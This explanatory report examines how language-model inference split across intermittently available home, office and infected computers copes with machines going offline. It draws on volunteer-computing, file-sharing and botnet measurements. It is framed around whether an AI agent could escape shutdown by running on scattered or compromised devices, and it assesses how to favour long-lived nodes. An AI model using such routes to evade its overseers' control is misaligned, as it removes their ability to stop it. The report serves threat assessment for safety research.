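# Node churn and fault tolerance in language model inference spread across intermittently available machines

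## Why does one missing machine stop the whole model?

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Inference means running a finished model to produce text, whereas training produces the model itself. Most inference happens in data centres, on specialised processors joined by very fast links. The largest models do not fit on one processor, and often not on one computer, so operators already divide them among several machines. In principle, those machines could be gaming PCs and office desktops in different cities, connected by ordinary broadband.

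The owners of these computers may shut them down, close the lid or want the graphics card back for a game. Engineers call each machine in a distributed system a *node*, and the rate at which nodes leave and join *churn*. Many distributed systems handle churn well, but a language model divided across machines handles it badly because of the way it produces text.

The question comes up in AI safety because of agents, which are language models set up to carry out tasks by issuing commands, taking in the results and continuing, sometimes for thousands of steps. When an agent runs on rented servers, the company that owns them knows which account is paying and can switch the machine off. Some researchers worry about agents outside anyone's control that run instead on scattered consumer devices, where no single company could do that. Whether this is realistic depends on security, money and whether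 a large model can keep working while the machines running it keep going offline.

### Tokens and layers

A model handles text in tokens, which are short words or fragments of words. Meta's Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, and a token of English text averages 3.94 characters, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). To make a prediction, the model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers representing the token, alters it using the layer's own weights, which are numbers set during training, and passes it to the next layer. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 has 80 layers, and its list is 8,192 numbers long. It is no longer a leading model, but it is the example here because its dimensions are public and convenient.

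The layers have to run in order, since layer 41 works on the output of layer 40. The whole stack has to run again for every token, because each new token depends on the ones before it. An answer of 500 tokens, around 330 words, takes 500 passes through all 80 layers. Speculative decoding reduces the number of passes by having a small model draft several tokens that the large one checks together, but each pass through the large model still uses every layer.

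Models are split across machines because of their size. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) points out that the 70-billion-parameter Llama takes up 140 GB with each weight stored in two bytes, while a single data-centre accelerator has 80 GB of memory. Recent open models are far bigger. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is a download of about 1.56 TB, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, according to iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3’s open weights are here, but your Mac probably can’t run them*. Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for any one token, but the rest cannot safely be absent because the selection changes from token to token, and all 93 layers still have to run.

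A single computer can also run a model that is too big for its graphics card by keeping the weights in ordinary memory and loading them a few layers at a time, but this is slow. Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues (2023) calculated in *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* that a 175-billion-parameter model run this way on one card would need 11 seconds per token even with the best hardware. Sending a few numbers to another computer can be faster.

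### One token's trip through four machines

Layer-sharded inference splits a model into groups of consecutive layers and runs the groups on different machines. The group on one node is a *stage*. A *chain* is the sequence of nodes that together hold every layer and serve one request. The *client* is the node that submits the request and collects the output.

In a chain of four nodes, A to D, each node holds 20 of Llama's 80 layers. The client looks up the latest token's list of 8,192 numbers in a table and sends it to A. At two bytes per number, the list is about 16 KB. A runs layers 1 to 20 and produces a new list of the same length. These intermediate numbers are called *activations*. A sends them to B, which runs layers 21 to 40 and sends its result to C, and so on. D returns the final activations to the client, which converts them into a score for each of the 128,000 possible tokens and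 picks one. The client then looks up the new token and repeats the process.

Each token therefore requires five small transfers, so a 500-token answer requires 2,500, one after another. Real traffic is about the size this arithmetic predicts. In *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*, Chen, Duan and colleagues (2026) ran a 30-billion-parameter model across three nodes and recorded 416 KB per hop for a batch of 32 requests, or 13 KB per request.

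Much more stays behind than travels. Inside every layer, a step called attention brings in information from earlier tokens. For this the layer computes two sets of numbers for each token, a key and a value. The key determines how strongly later tokens will draw on this one, and the value is what they draw. Neither changes afterwards, so the layer stores both instead of working them out again for every new token. The store is the *KV cache*. Its size per token is

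2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number,

where the 2 stands for keys and values, and a head is one of several attention calculations that run side by side in a layer. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama this gives 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes. Each of the four nodes thus keeps about 82 KB for every token and passes on 16 KB. By the end of a 128,000-token text the whole cache has grown to 42 GB, or about 10.5 GB per node. None of it crosses the network in normal running. The weights and the cache stay where they are and only activations move, which is the attraction of the arrangement as *Parallax* (2025) describes it.

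Most requests include existing text, such as a document, a set of instructions or a long history of earlier steps. The model has to build a KV cache for all of it before writing anything, a phase called *prefill*. Since the text already exists, the model can process many tokens at once, which is much faster per token than writing them. Nodes also send more data at a time. For a 10,000-token document, 164 MB of activations must cross every link in the chain, which takes about 13 seconds per link at 100 Mbit/s.

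### What disappears with a node

If C drops out halfway through the answer, B has nowhere to send its activations and D has nothing to work on. B can't skip C and send them straight to D, because training fitted D's weights to the output of layer 60, not layer 40. If the chain was working on 32 requests at once, all 32 stop. *Towards Resiliency in Large Language Model Serving with KevlarFlow* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this failure in a four-stage data-centre system, where one failed node leaves three healthy ones idle under standard software.

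Losing C's layers is inconvenient but simple to fix. The weights are the same for every user and inference never alters them, so another node may already hold a copy. If none does, a replacement can download one. A quarter of the model is 35 GB, which takes about 47 minutes to download at 100 Mbit/s. Qian and colleagues report that even in data centres, restarting a failed node and reloading its weights can take 10 minutes.

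C's part of the KV cache can't be downloaded unless someone copied it in advance, because it came from this one conversation and existed only in C's memory. A replacement has to recompute it from the activations that layer 40 produced for every token so far. B did not need to keep those activations after sending them to C, and it can't recover them from its own cache, which holds only the keys and values of layers 21 to 40. So A and B have to run the entire text through their layers again to give C's replacement its input. D's cache is still good, but D can't use it until the replacement has rebuilt C's part.

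The lost cache can be rebuilt because the client still has the text, but rebuilding takes longer as the text grows. *LUMEN* (2026), a study of failure recovery, uses as one of its baselines rerunning prefill from scratch for every interrupted request. The delay is tolerable for a short chat, but a million tokens on a 405-billion-parameter model can take 20 minutes on a server with eight H100 accelerators. *GhostServe* (Jayakody, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives that figure as a reason for saving the cache as it grows. Agents with long histories face the longer delays, and home computers would be slower than eight H100s. Systems built for unreliable nodes, such as Petals, prepare for the loss by saving past activations at the client.

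The size of the cache depends heavily on the model. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) lists 516 KB per token for the 405-billion-parameter Llama and 70 KB for the larger DeepSeek-V3. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the part of the cache that grows with the text takes only 890 bytes per token, so a million tokens fit in less than 1 GB. A spare copy of a cache that small would take little bandwidth to send to another machine, so for models like this one, cache size is no longer a reason to think churn must be ruinous. If there is no spare copy, however, the cache is still lost when the machine holding it disappears.

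The same design makes the model harder to split across nodes. Each layer passes four parallel lists of 5,120 numbers to the next. At two bytes per number, that is about 41 KB per token, many times what the cache takes per token. The upper 20 of the 40 layers also share one set of keys and values for the long-range part of attention. If those 20 layers were split between two nodes, the second would need the shared keys and values as well as the activations. DeepSeek's engineers handled this in training by adding the shared data to what one stage sends the next.

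### Splitting by layers or within layers

A model can also be split within its layers. In tensor parallelism, each machine holds a slice of every layer. The machines all work on the same layer at once and must combine their partial results before any of them can start the next. This is fast in a data centre because several processors share the work on each token, but combining results over the internet is slow. A model with 80 layers needs at least 80 exchanges per token, compared with five transfers in the four-node chain. If each takes 50 milliseconds, the delays alone add up to 4 seconds per token with tensor parallelism and a quarter of a second with the chain.

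Home connections are poorly suited to constant data exchange. Chen and colleagues put their speed at 20 to 500 Mbit/s, about 500 to 2,000 times slower than links inside a cluster. In their three-node test, which already used layer splitting, sending activations took 17.8% of the inference time inside a data centre and 56.6% when the nodes were in Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania.

For a single request, network delay slows inference more than low bandwidth does. Borzunov and colleagues ran Llama 2, an older 70-billion-parameter model, on three servers with simulated network conditions. On short texts, the speed stayed at 2.29 tokens per second when they cut the bandwidth from 1 Gbit/s to 100 Mbit/s, but fell to 1.57 when they raised the round-trip delay from under 5 milliseconds to 100. This favours giving each machine whole layers, so that data crosses the network fewer times, even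 if each crossing carries a little more.

Splitting each layer across machines would not solve the problem either, because a machine that drops out takes a piece of every layer and a piece of the KV cache with it. *FailSafe* (2025), which deals with tensor parallelism inside one server, notes that a single processor failure can halt everything.

### Why volunteer computing does not have this problem

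Scientists have used unreliable home computers on a large scale for more than two decades. The best-known software for this, BOINC, sends scientific calculations to volunteers' PCs and phones. In *BOINC*, Anderson (2018) counted about 700,000 active devices across some 30 projects and listed computers joining and leaving as an ordinary condition of the work.

BOINC can tolerate missing machines because its jobs are independent. A project divides its calculation into pieces that ideally take about an hour each. A volunteer's computer downloads one, works on it without communicating with other volunteers' machines and uploads the result. The program can save its progress to disk every few minutes, so a computer switched off at night can resume where it stopped. If no result has arrived by the deadline, the server treats the copy as lost and issues another. For projects where only the total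 amount of work done matters, Anderson considers a deadline of a few weeks appropriate. A chain of machines running a language model, by contrast, has to produce its next token in about a second to be of much use.

A model small enough for one home computer fits the BOINC pattern well, because each request is a separate job and losing a machine loses only one answer. A model that needs several machines at once is harder to run this way. If 1,000 PCs are each working on a separate one-hour job and one vanishes, the project loses at most an hour of that machine's time and the other 999 carry on. If the same PCs are arranged in 250 chains of four, every departure also stops the other three machines in its chain.

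Chains of consumer hardware can be much longer than four machines. Borzunov and colleagues estimated that BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, would need 44 common gaming graphics cards to run with uncompressed weights. If those cards were in 44 different people's PCs, one owner shutting down for the evening would stop the model on the other 43.

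## How often do home and office computers go offline?

How often shutdowns cause problems depends on how people use their computers. Researchers have measured this in several ways that are easy to confuse.

A *session* is one unbroken period in which a node is usable. *Availability* is the fraction of time it is usable. *Host lifetime* is the time from a node's first appearance to its final departure, across many sessions. A gaming PC that its owner switches on from 6 pm to 11 pm every day and throws out after two years has 5-hour sessions, 21% availability and a host lifetime of two years. A PC with a faulty network adapter that drops the connection for two minutes every hour has a higher availability, 97%, but its sessions are all shorter than an hour.

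Session length determines how often a chain breaks in the middle of an answer, and availability determines how many machines can work at any moment. When host lifetimes are short, the system has to keep finding new machines and sending them gigabytes of weights.

### On, connected and free

A computer can be on and reachable but unavailable for inference, for example when its owner is playing a game that keeps the graphics card busy. Studies of file-sharing networks usually record whether a machine responds. Studies of volunteer computing can also record whether the processor is free for donated work, which is closer to what inference needs.

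For *The Computational and Storage Potential of Volunteer Computing*, Anderson and Fedak examined about 330,000 computers in February 2006. The computers were taking part in SETI@home, a BOINC project that searched radio telescope recordings for signals from other civilisations. On average, BOINC was running 81% of the time, and on most machines it ran for about as long as the computer was on. While BOINC was running, the computer had a network connection 83% of the time, and the owner's settings allowed BOINC to work 84% of the time.

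The last two figures are fractions of BOINC's running time, not of the whole day. The average computer was therefore on and allowed to work about 68% of the time (0.81 × 0.84). Requiring a network connection as well brings this down to 56%, if connections failed independently of the owners' settings. Some of these volunteers still used telephone modems, so the connection figure is probably too low for a home with broadband today.

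Anderson later put availability at about 60% for desktops and 40% for mobile devices, citing studies from 2011 and 2012. BOINC runs on a phone only when the phone is plugged in and fully charged, so an unplugged phone can be on and connected all day and still count as unavailable.

Anderson and Fedak found an average host lifetime of 91 days. They counted only computers that had not made contact for at least a month, which left out all the machines still taking part, and they note that this makes the figure too low. Resetting BOINC also made an old computer look like a new one. At an average lifetime of 91 days, a system with 1,000 active machines would have to replace about 11 every day to stay the same size.

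### Six groups of SETI@home computers

Averages over hundreds of thousands of machines hide large differences between them. Javadi, Kondo and colleagues studied these differences in *Discovering Statistical Models of Availability in Large Distributed Systems*, using records they collected from about 230,000 SETI@home computers between April 2007 and January 2009. BOINC logged when each computer's processor became free and when it stopped being free. The logs contained 102 million periods when the processor was free, totalling 57,800 years, or about five hours per period on average. BOINC also ran a speed test every five days, which interrupted the longest periods, so the researchers joined these back together.

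The researchers wanted to describe each computer with a probability distribution, which works only if its behaviour is random and doesn't change over time. A timetable would better describe a PC that its owner switches on at nine every morning. They therefore ran three tests on the 168,751 computers with enough data. The first compared each period with the computer's average, the second with the period before, and the third with all earlier periods to look for a trend. Only 35,686 computers, or 21%, passed all three tests for both their usable and their unusable periods.

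The researchers then sorted these 35,686 computers into six groups by the pattern of their usable periods. The table gives the averages for each group. The availability column was calculated for this report by dividing usable time by total time.

| Computers | Share of those modelled | Average usable period | Average unusable period | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23,494 | 66% | 4.62 hours | 13.19 hours | 26% |
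| 3,348 | 9% | 15.58 hours | 11.87 hours | 57% |
| 3,328 | 9% | 30.54 hours | 11.93 hours | 72% |
| 3,863 | 11% | 51.73 hours | 11.40 hours | 82% |
| 1,516 | 4% | 90.22 hours | 17.42 hours | 84% |
| 137 | 0.4% | 132.66 hours | 12.15 hours | 92% |

Two thirds of the computers were usable only about a quarter of the time. But around 15% averaged more than two days per session, and a system that could find those machines would be interrupted much less often than one that picked at random. Weighting each group by its number of computers gives an overall availability of about 42%, well below the 68% from 2006. The difference may come from which machines were counted. Anderson and Fedak included only computers that had completed work in the previous two weeks, while the 42% covers only the minority that passed the randomness tests.

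Javadi and colleagues found that a machine's group couldn't be predicted from whether it was a home, work or school computer, because each group had about the same mix of the three as the whole. Time zone and processor speed didn't explain the groups either. It seems one has to watch the machines for a while to find the steady ones.

The interruptions varied even more than the sessions. For the largest group, the researchers' fitted model draws about 40% of the unusable periods from a distribution averaging 32 hours, 30% from one averaging 45 minutes and 30% from one averaging 5 minutes. In the group that averaged 90 usable hours, 68% come from a distribution averaging less than two minutes. The records don't give causes, but gaps this short look more like an owner briefly using the computer than a shutdown. They would still interrupt a chain, though the weights might well still be on the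 machine when it became free again.

### Why time already spent online matters

The average session is also misleading by itself, because a few very long sessions pull it up. In the SETI@home data, the shortest 80% of usable periods made up only about 10% of the usable time. Javadi and colleagues found that a *Weibull distribution* fitted the 35,686 computers best when they pooled them all. Under this distribution, the probability that a session lasts longer than a time t is

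exp(−(t / scale)^shape).

The scale lengthens or shortens all sessions by the same factor. The shape determines how the risk of leaving changes as a session goes on. If the shape is 1, the risk is constant, so a computer that has been on for ten hours is as likely to leave in the next hour as one that has just started. If the shape is above 1, the risk rises, as it does for parts that wear out. If it is below 1, the risk falls, so the longer a session has lasted, the longer it will probably continue.

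The pooled fit has a shape of 0.393 and a scale of 2.964 hours, which implies an average session of about 10.35 hours and a median of about 70 minutes. A new session has a 52% chance of lasting its first hour. After ten hours, the chance of lasting one more hour is 94%, and after a full day it is 96%.

Part of this effect comes from mixing different computers together. The ones still online after ten hours are disproportionately the steady ones, so the risk of going offline would appear to fall even if it were constant for each machine. But the pattern also appears within the six groups. The largest has a Weibull shape of 0.431 and a median session of about 43 minutes, and the other five fit gamma distributions with shapes also below 1. Whatever the reason, a machine that has been on since yesterday is more likely to stay online than one that appeared five minutes ago.

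### What file-sharing networks add

File-sharing programs also run on home computers whose owners can disconnect at any time. For *Long Term Study of Peer Behavior in the KAD DHT*, Steiner, En-Najjary and Biersack contacted a sample of computers on KAD, the search network of the eDonkey file-sharing system, every five minutes for six months in 2006 and 2007. The median session was 155 minutes for computers that were online at the first check and 75 minutes for those that first appeared later that day.

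A snapshot of which computers are online is more likely to catch a long session than a short one. Suppose one PC stays online for 24 hours, while 24 others take turns being online for an hour each. Of the 25 sessions that day, 24 last only an hour. Yet at any moment two PCs are online, and one of them is the PC with the 24-hour session.

Stutzbach (2006), in *Measuring and Characterizing Properties of Peer-to-Peer Systems*, found that most sessions in three networks were short, but most of the computers online at a given moment had been there for hours. The share that had been online for more than five hours was roughly 40% in Gnutella, 55% in Kad and 60% among BitTorrent users sharing copies of Linux. A client assembling a chain chooses among machines that are online now, so it is more likely to pick machines with long sessions than a list of all sessions would suggest.

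Preferring machines that have been online for a long time improves the odds further, but time online is an unreliable guide to how long any one machine will stay. Of the Gnutella computers that had already been online for eight hours, about half stayed for at least another eight, but a fifth left within two. Stutzbach concluded that the rule is useful only where a wrong guess does little harm, and in a chain a wrong guess can stop every other machine.

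Small measurement errors can also change the results greatly. Stutzbach calculated that if a researcher contacts a computer every five minutes and 1% of the attempts fail by chance, 94% of day-long sessions will seem to end early. Steiner and colleagues corrected for this by ignoring a single missed reply between two successful ones, which raised their average session from 114 to 169 minutes. Ignoring up to five missed replies in a row raised it to 238 minutes. That may be the right correction for studying users' habits, but in a chain of computers generating tokens, one that doesn't answer for 25 minutes is unavailable, even if its owner never touched it.

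More recent data come from IPFS, a network in which people store and share files on their own machines. *Design and Evaluation of IPFS* (2022) covers 467,134 sessions, of which 87.6% lasted less than 8 hours and only 2.5% lasted more than 24 hours. Fewer than 2.3% of the nodes were in commercial clouds, so most probably ran on personal computers or on an organisation's own hardware. Only 1.4% of the nodes were reachable more than 90% of the time. This last figure is probably too low, because ten internet addresses accounted for almost 66,000 of the roughly 199,000 node identities, but excluding those identities would raise it only to about 2%.

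A session in these networks often ends because someone closed the program, not because the computer went off. *Mapping the Interplanetary Filesystem* (2020), based on a seven-day survey, suggests that people start IPFS when they want it and shut it down afterwards. Steiner and colleagues think that many KAD users left as soon as their downloads finished, partly because the files were often under copyright. A connection can also end while the program is still running. According to *Passively Measuring IPFS Churn and Network Size* (2022), IPFS nodes routinely drop connections to limit how many they have open, and this ended more connections than departures did. File-sharing sessions are therefore a poor guide to how long a PC stays switched on, though a better one to how long people leave an optional program running.

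Measurements of host lifetimes have a similar problem, because some KAD users took a new identity every time they connected. Steiner and colleagues therefore followed about 140,000 users whose internet addresses stayed the same, and found that half of them kept using KAD for six months or more. That is longer than the 91 days for SETI@home, but the sample was skewed towards long-term users because it included only computers that were online with the same identity on two dates ten days apart. This excluded anyone who tried the program once and gave up.

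### Offices, campuses and the owner's day

Office computers can be much steadier than this. Douceur, in *Is Remote Host Availability Governed by a Universal Law?*, compared 51,662 computers on Microsoft's corporate network in 1999 with machines running the Gnutella and Napster file-sharing programs in 2001. The fitted curves imply that the median Microsoft computer was reachable about 96% of the time and the median Gnutella computer about half the time. Douceur's explanation was that some machines go on and off in a regular cycle, such as overnight or at weekends, while others stay on all the time. On this explanation, only 14% of the Microsoft computers belonged mainly to the cycling group, compared with 57% for Gnutella and 51% for Napster.

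However, these figures measure only whether a computer was reachable. Microsoft's computers answered an hourly network message, which doesn't show whether an employee was using them. The measurements also come from desktops at a software company in the 1990s, and an office where people take laptops home at night would have very different figures.

The newest evidence on graphics cards whose owners reclaim them comes from a university. In *ReclaimNet*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a sharing system for two months on 54 machines, many of them with gaming cards such as the RTX 3090 and 4090. The professors and laboratories that owned the machines could take them back at any time, and they gave no notice in 42% of departures. These sudden departures clustered around lunch, from 11:30 to 13:00, and in the early evening, from 17:30 to 20:00. They were up to six times as frequent at the busiest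 times as at the quietest.

The campus network was also slowest when owners were most likely to reclaim their machines, because people were using both. So the network tends to be slow when a system most needs to move work to other machines. Jia and colleagues saw as many as seven machines leave at once, about 13% of the total. Simple calculations of a chain's reliability don't account for this, because they treat each departure as independent.

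Home users also follow a daily pattern, with the number of KAD users in each country peaking at around 9 pm local time. An evening peak suits a file-sharing network, which needs computers to be on, but it may suit borrowed graphics cards less, since a PC that is on at 9 pm is often on because someone is using it. These national patterns don't make individual machines predictable, though. Steiner and colleagues found that the hours a user spent online varied widely from day to day, and an earlier study cited by Javadi and colleagues found repeated daily cycles in only about 6% of SETI@home computers.

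### How far the figures apply today

The volunteer figures are probably too optimistic for ordinary computers. In 2006 about one PC in a thousand took part in projects like SETI@home, and their owners liked the idea of their computers working while they were away. Anderson and Fedak report that 71.9% of them let BOINC run while using the mouse or keyboard. This was easy to tolerate because SETI@home needed only about 32 MB of memory. In the 44-card example of BLOOM, each graphics card would have to hold about 8 GB of weights, and its owner would notice when a game failed to load.

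Today's volunteers may be even more unusual. Brown (2022), in *Web-based volunteer distributed computing for handling time-critical urgent workloads*, notes that the number of people donating processor time has fallen in recent years and blames the need to install special software. Those who still volunteer are likely to be the most committed.

Some of the errors instead make computers seem less available than they are. BOINC stops whenever the owner's settings tell it to, so its usable periods are shorter than the time the computer is on. Javadi and colleagues also required at least 30 periods from each computer. A machine like those in their steadiest group would take about six months to reach that number, so the method tended to exclude the most reliable computers along with the newest ones. Compromised machines are a separate case because their owners never agreed to take part and have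 no reason to leave them on.

Designs for home inference sometimes use much higher availability figures. In *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join*, Lin and Zhang (2026) propose a market for the spare time of home graphics cards. Their example of the value of spare copies uses machines that are available 90% of the time, but this figure is not a measurement, and they warn that home machines "sleep and disconnect" and that real failures are correlated. In the SETI@home data, only the smallest group, with 137 of the 35,686 computers, averaged more than 90%. A range of 40% to 70% is more defensible for ordinary home machines. A typical session lasts an hour or two, though a minority of machines stay on for days.

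Even that range rests mostly on computers from before 2012. Neither SETI@home study separates laptops from desktops or records sleep settings, and both omissions matter more now that many people's only computer is a laptop. Closing the lid usually puts a laptop to sleep, which stops the processor and cuts the connection, so a laptop can drop out several times a day without being turned off. Both studies also measured processors, whereas inference on home machines would depend mainly on graphics cards. A gaming PC's card might be free all day while its owner works in a browser, then in use for games all evening.

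## How long do machines in botnets stay online?

A *botnet* is a group of devices running malicious software that lets someone other than their owners control them. Each infected device is a *bot*. Criminals use botnets to steal bank details, send spam and flood websites with traffic. The machines available to an agent running on compromised computers may be more like bots than like the computers of SETI@home's volunteers.

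Defenders measure botnets in two main ways. Many bots regularly contact a central server for instructions. If defenders can redirect this traffic to their own server, called a *sinkhole*, they can log every bot that makes contact. In other botnets, which are peer-to-peer, the bots pass instructions to each other. Researchers can study these with a *crawler*, a program that collects bots' addresses from other bots and repeatedly checks which ones respond. Like most studies of file-sharing networks, both methods show whether a machine responds, not whether its processor or graphics card is free.

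### Five to seven hours in Hajime

Hajime is a peer-to-peer botnet of household devices, mostly home routers. In *Measurement and Analysis of Hajime, a Peer-to-peer IoT Botnet*, Herwig, Harvey and colleagues searched its network every 16 minutes from late January to the end of May 2018 and grouped the results into 20-minute intervals. For the first two months, about 40,000 bots were online at a time. That total stayed steady even though about 2,000 bots arrived or left in each interval.

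The researchers identified each bot by its key, a long number that the bot generates, and defined its lifetime as the time between the first and last sighting of that key. The median lifetime was 5.6 hours in a ten-day period in March. It was 6.9 hours in a similar period in April, after the botnet had spread to a new group of routers. The share of bots lasting more than a day rose from 18.3% to 23.7%.

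These figures are closer to session lengths than to host lifetimes, because a bot makes a new key every time it restarts. If a router's owner unplugs it once a day and it rejoins the botnet each time, it will look like about 120 different bots over four months. In the ten days in March, the researchers counted 765,729 keys in Brazil alone. Some updates to Hajime's software also change the keys, so the researchers took both medians from periods without those updates.

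Why the sessions were so short is unclear. Herwig and colleagues cite research showing that home routers restart about once a day in developing countries and once a month in developed ones. If restarts explained most of the churn, bots in the United States should have lasted longer than those in India and Brazil, but they generally didn't last as long. The creators of Carna, a 2012 botnet of about 420,000 devices, claimed that about 85% of their bots were available at any time. A router can stay on for weeks while the malicious program on it stops and starts, so the device may be available much more of the time than the program.

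### Infected PCs

The Sality and ZeroAccess botnets ran largely on home and office computers, which makes them more relevant to language models. In *Advanced Monitoring in P2P Botnets*, Karuppayah (2016) measured two versions of Sality and four ZeroAccess networks for two weeks each in late 2015. The crawler contacted each machine every 30 seconds and treated a session as over after two minutes without a reply. These short intervals are a better test for inference than Hajime's 20-minute ones, because even a short silence stops a chain.

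Karuppayah doesn't list average session lengths, but the published totals give an upper limit. In one ZeroAccess network, the crawler counted an average of 5,343 machines per hour and recorded 611,134 sessions over the 336 hours. If all 5,343 had been online for the full hour each time, the average session would have lasted 5,343 × 336 / 611,134 = 2.9 hours. Some were online for only part of the hour, so the true average is lower. The table gives this upper limit for all six networks, and the shape of the Weibull distribution that Karuppayah fitted to the session lengths.

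| Network | Machines seen per hour | Sessions in two weeks | Average session, at most | Weibull shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sality version 3 | 1,581 | 53,147 | 10.0 hours | 0.28 |
| Sality version 4 | 189 | 17,952 | 3.5 hours | 0.22 |
| ZeroAccess 16464 | 5,343 | 611,134 | 2.9 hours | 0.22 |
| ZeroAccess 16465 | 1,454 | 349,401 | 1.4 hours | 0.18 |
| ZeroAccess 16470 | 2,172 | 560,700 | 1.3 hours | 0.19 |
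| ZeroAccess 16471 | 2,535 | 350,963 | 2.4 hours | 0.21 |

For comparison, sessions in the pooled SETI@home data averaged about 10 hours. Only one of the six botnets could have come close to that, though part of the difference may come from Karuppayah's stricter rule for ending a session.

The shapes of around 0.2 are lower than SETI@home's 0.393, so the risk of leaving falls faster as a session goes on. With a shape of 0.2, a machine that has been online for ten hours is about a sixth as likely to leave in the next few minutes as one that has been online for one hour, compared with about a quarter as likely with SETI@home's shape. The fitted curves are less useful for typical session lengths. They imply a median of under a minute in five of the six networks, and Karuppayah notes that they underestimate most lengths.

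As in file-sharing networks, long sessions make up a far larger share of the sessions in progress at a given moment than of all sessions recorded. In ZeroAccess 16464, only 0.3% of recorded sessions lasted four days or more, but 19% of the sessions in progress at a given moment lasted that long. So even a botnet with very high churn has a core of machines that stay online for days.

Only 1.9% to 6.4% of the ZeroAccess machines, depending on the network, could accept a connection from outside. The rest were behind home routers or similar equipment that blocks unexpected incoming traffic. Two such machines can both be online and still be unable to reach each other directly, so availability figures overstate how many machines could easily pass activations to each other.

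### Night and day

Infected PCs also go online and offline with their owners' daily routines. In *Modeling Botnet Propagation Using Time Zones*, Dagon, Zou and Lee redirected the traffic of about 50 botnets to a sinkhole over six months. The largest had more than 350,000 machines. Around New Year 2005, they estimated how many of its machines were online in North America, Europe and Asia by counting the connection requests from each region per minute.

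The number in North America was lowest at around 11:00 UTC, which is 6 am on the east coast of the United States and 3 am on the west coast. Asia, about 12 hours away, was near its peak then. The researchers suspect that people were turning their computers off at night. They also compared three botnets that exploited the same software flaw and found similar daily patterns in all three.

A chain of machines from one region would therefore tend to lose several on the same evening. Choosing machines from several regions would keep the number online steadier, but the longer network delays would slow every token.

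Machines can also become harder to reach at certain hours without being switched off. Böck, Sundermann and colleagues (2023), in *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet*, tracked Hajime and Mozi, another botnet of household devices, for more than eight months. Mozi's bots seemed to be affected much more than Hajime's when Chinese networks slowed down in the evenings. The crawlers would resend an unanswered request up to five times and wait up to 62 seconds in total. A bot that took that long to respond would still count as online, but it would be of little use in a chain.

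### Cleanup takes years

Sessions in these botnets last for hours, but a computer can remain infected for years. The best evidence comes from Conficker, which infected Windows computers from late 2008. Defenders took over the internet domains that its bots used to contact their controllers. The attackers later abandoned the botnet, but a huge number of infected machines kept contacting the defenders' sinkhole.

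*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) analysed the sinkhole's records from February 2009 to September 2014. The botnet peaked in most countries around the end of 2010 and then shrank by a roughly constant percentage each week. In the median country, the number of infected machines fell by 37% a year, halving about every 18 months. The decline ranged from about 23% a year in the slowest countries to more than 50% in the fastest. After six years, nearly a million machines were still infected.

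The researchers found that national campaigns to notify and help infected users had no visible effect on the speed of cleanup, although they had expected the campaigns to make it faster. Cleanup even seemed slower than the rate at which people were replacing Windows XP computers. One possible reason is that internet providers saw little urgency in removing a botnet that was already neutralised.

These rates are for whole countries, so they don't show how long any single machine stayed infected. Some companies cleaned their computers and Conficker infected them again, which looks the same in the records as an infection that was never removed. Conficker was also unusually easy to ignore, because by then it was doing very little.

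### Why it is hard to count bots

Many botnet studies can identify a machine only by its internet address, and internet providers often change their customers' addresses. According to Asghari and colleagues, a Dutch customer might keep the same address for months, while a German one typically got a new address every 24 hours. An infected German computer that stayed online all week would look like a series of machines that each stayed online for a day.

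Counting addresses as machines can distort results badly. *Your Botnet is My Botnet*, by Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues, describes how they took control of Torpig, a botnet that stole bank details and other data. Its bots sent an identifier derived from the computer's hard disk, according to slides from UC Santa Barbara (2013), so the researchers could count machines as well as addresses. Over ten days they saw 1,247,642 addresses but only about 182,800 machines, eWeek reported, a ratio of almost seven to one. Counting addresses separately for each day reduced the error but still overestimated the number of machines by 36.5%.

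Treating each address as a separate machine also affects measured session lengths. Karuppayah found that many Sality and ZeroAccess sessions ended at around 24 hours and suspected that internet providers were resetting the connections. An earlier study of the same botnets had found no sessions longer than a day, but Karuppayah observed some that lasted more than a week and suggests that the earlier researchers had counted every address as a new machine.

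Shared addresses cause the opposite error. Infected devices in one home usually share a public address, and some providers put many customers behind one. During the March period in the Hajime study, China averaged 3.68 bots per address, while Brazil averaged 1.33 addresses per bot. Counting addresses would therefore have underestimated the botnet's size in China and overestimated it in Brazil.

Böck, Levin and colleagues, in *How to Count Bots in Longitudinal Datasets of IP Addresses*, correct for changing addresses with a method called CARDCount. It uses separate data on how long each internet provider's customers keep an address. If an address lasts for a time d and the study lasts for a time T, the estimate is

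machines = addresses × the average of d / (d + T).

For example, if a provider changes every address after one day and the study lasts seven days, d / (d + T) is 1/8, so 800 addresses correspond to 100 machines. The divisor is eight rather than seven because the study usually begins partway through one address's day and ends partway through another's.

The researchers tested CARDCount on a network of small measuring devices, where they knew the true number of devices. A simple count of addresses was 1.14 times the true number over one day and 5.12 times over 28 days. CARDCount's estimates were 0.98 and 0.91 times the true number. They then applied CARDCount to the part of Hajime for which they had good data on addresses, and estimated that 33,496 addresses over 28 days belonged to 7,269 machines.

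On an average day the estimate was 4,108 machines, and the 28-day total was only about 1.8 times that. This suggests that many of the devices that seemed new to Hajime had been in it before. However, the method doesn't correct for shared addresses, and it tends to undercount when machines come and go. The data also covered only 1.5% of Hajime's addresses in that period.

Infrequent checks cause errors too. A crawler that contacts a machine every 16 minutes can miss a ten-minute session or mistake two short sessions for one long one. A single check can miss even more. *BotScan* (2026), which studies the servers that control botnets rather than the bots themselves, describes probing servers in 38 blocks of addresses every two days for 20 days. The median server answered only one probe in ten.

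*Challenges of Accurately Measuring Churn in P2P Botnets* (Böck, Karuppayah and colleagues, 2019) shows session lengths for Hide'n'Seek, another peer-to-peer botnet. All the bots at one internet provider seemed to disconnect at once, after 148.16 hours, or just over six days. The researchers attribute this to changing addresses and the lack of permanent identifiers, which would mean the bots were still running but the crawler could no longer recognise them.

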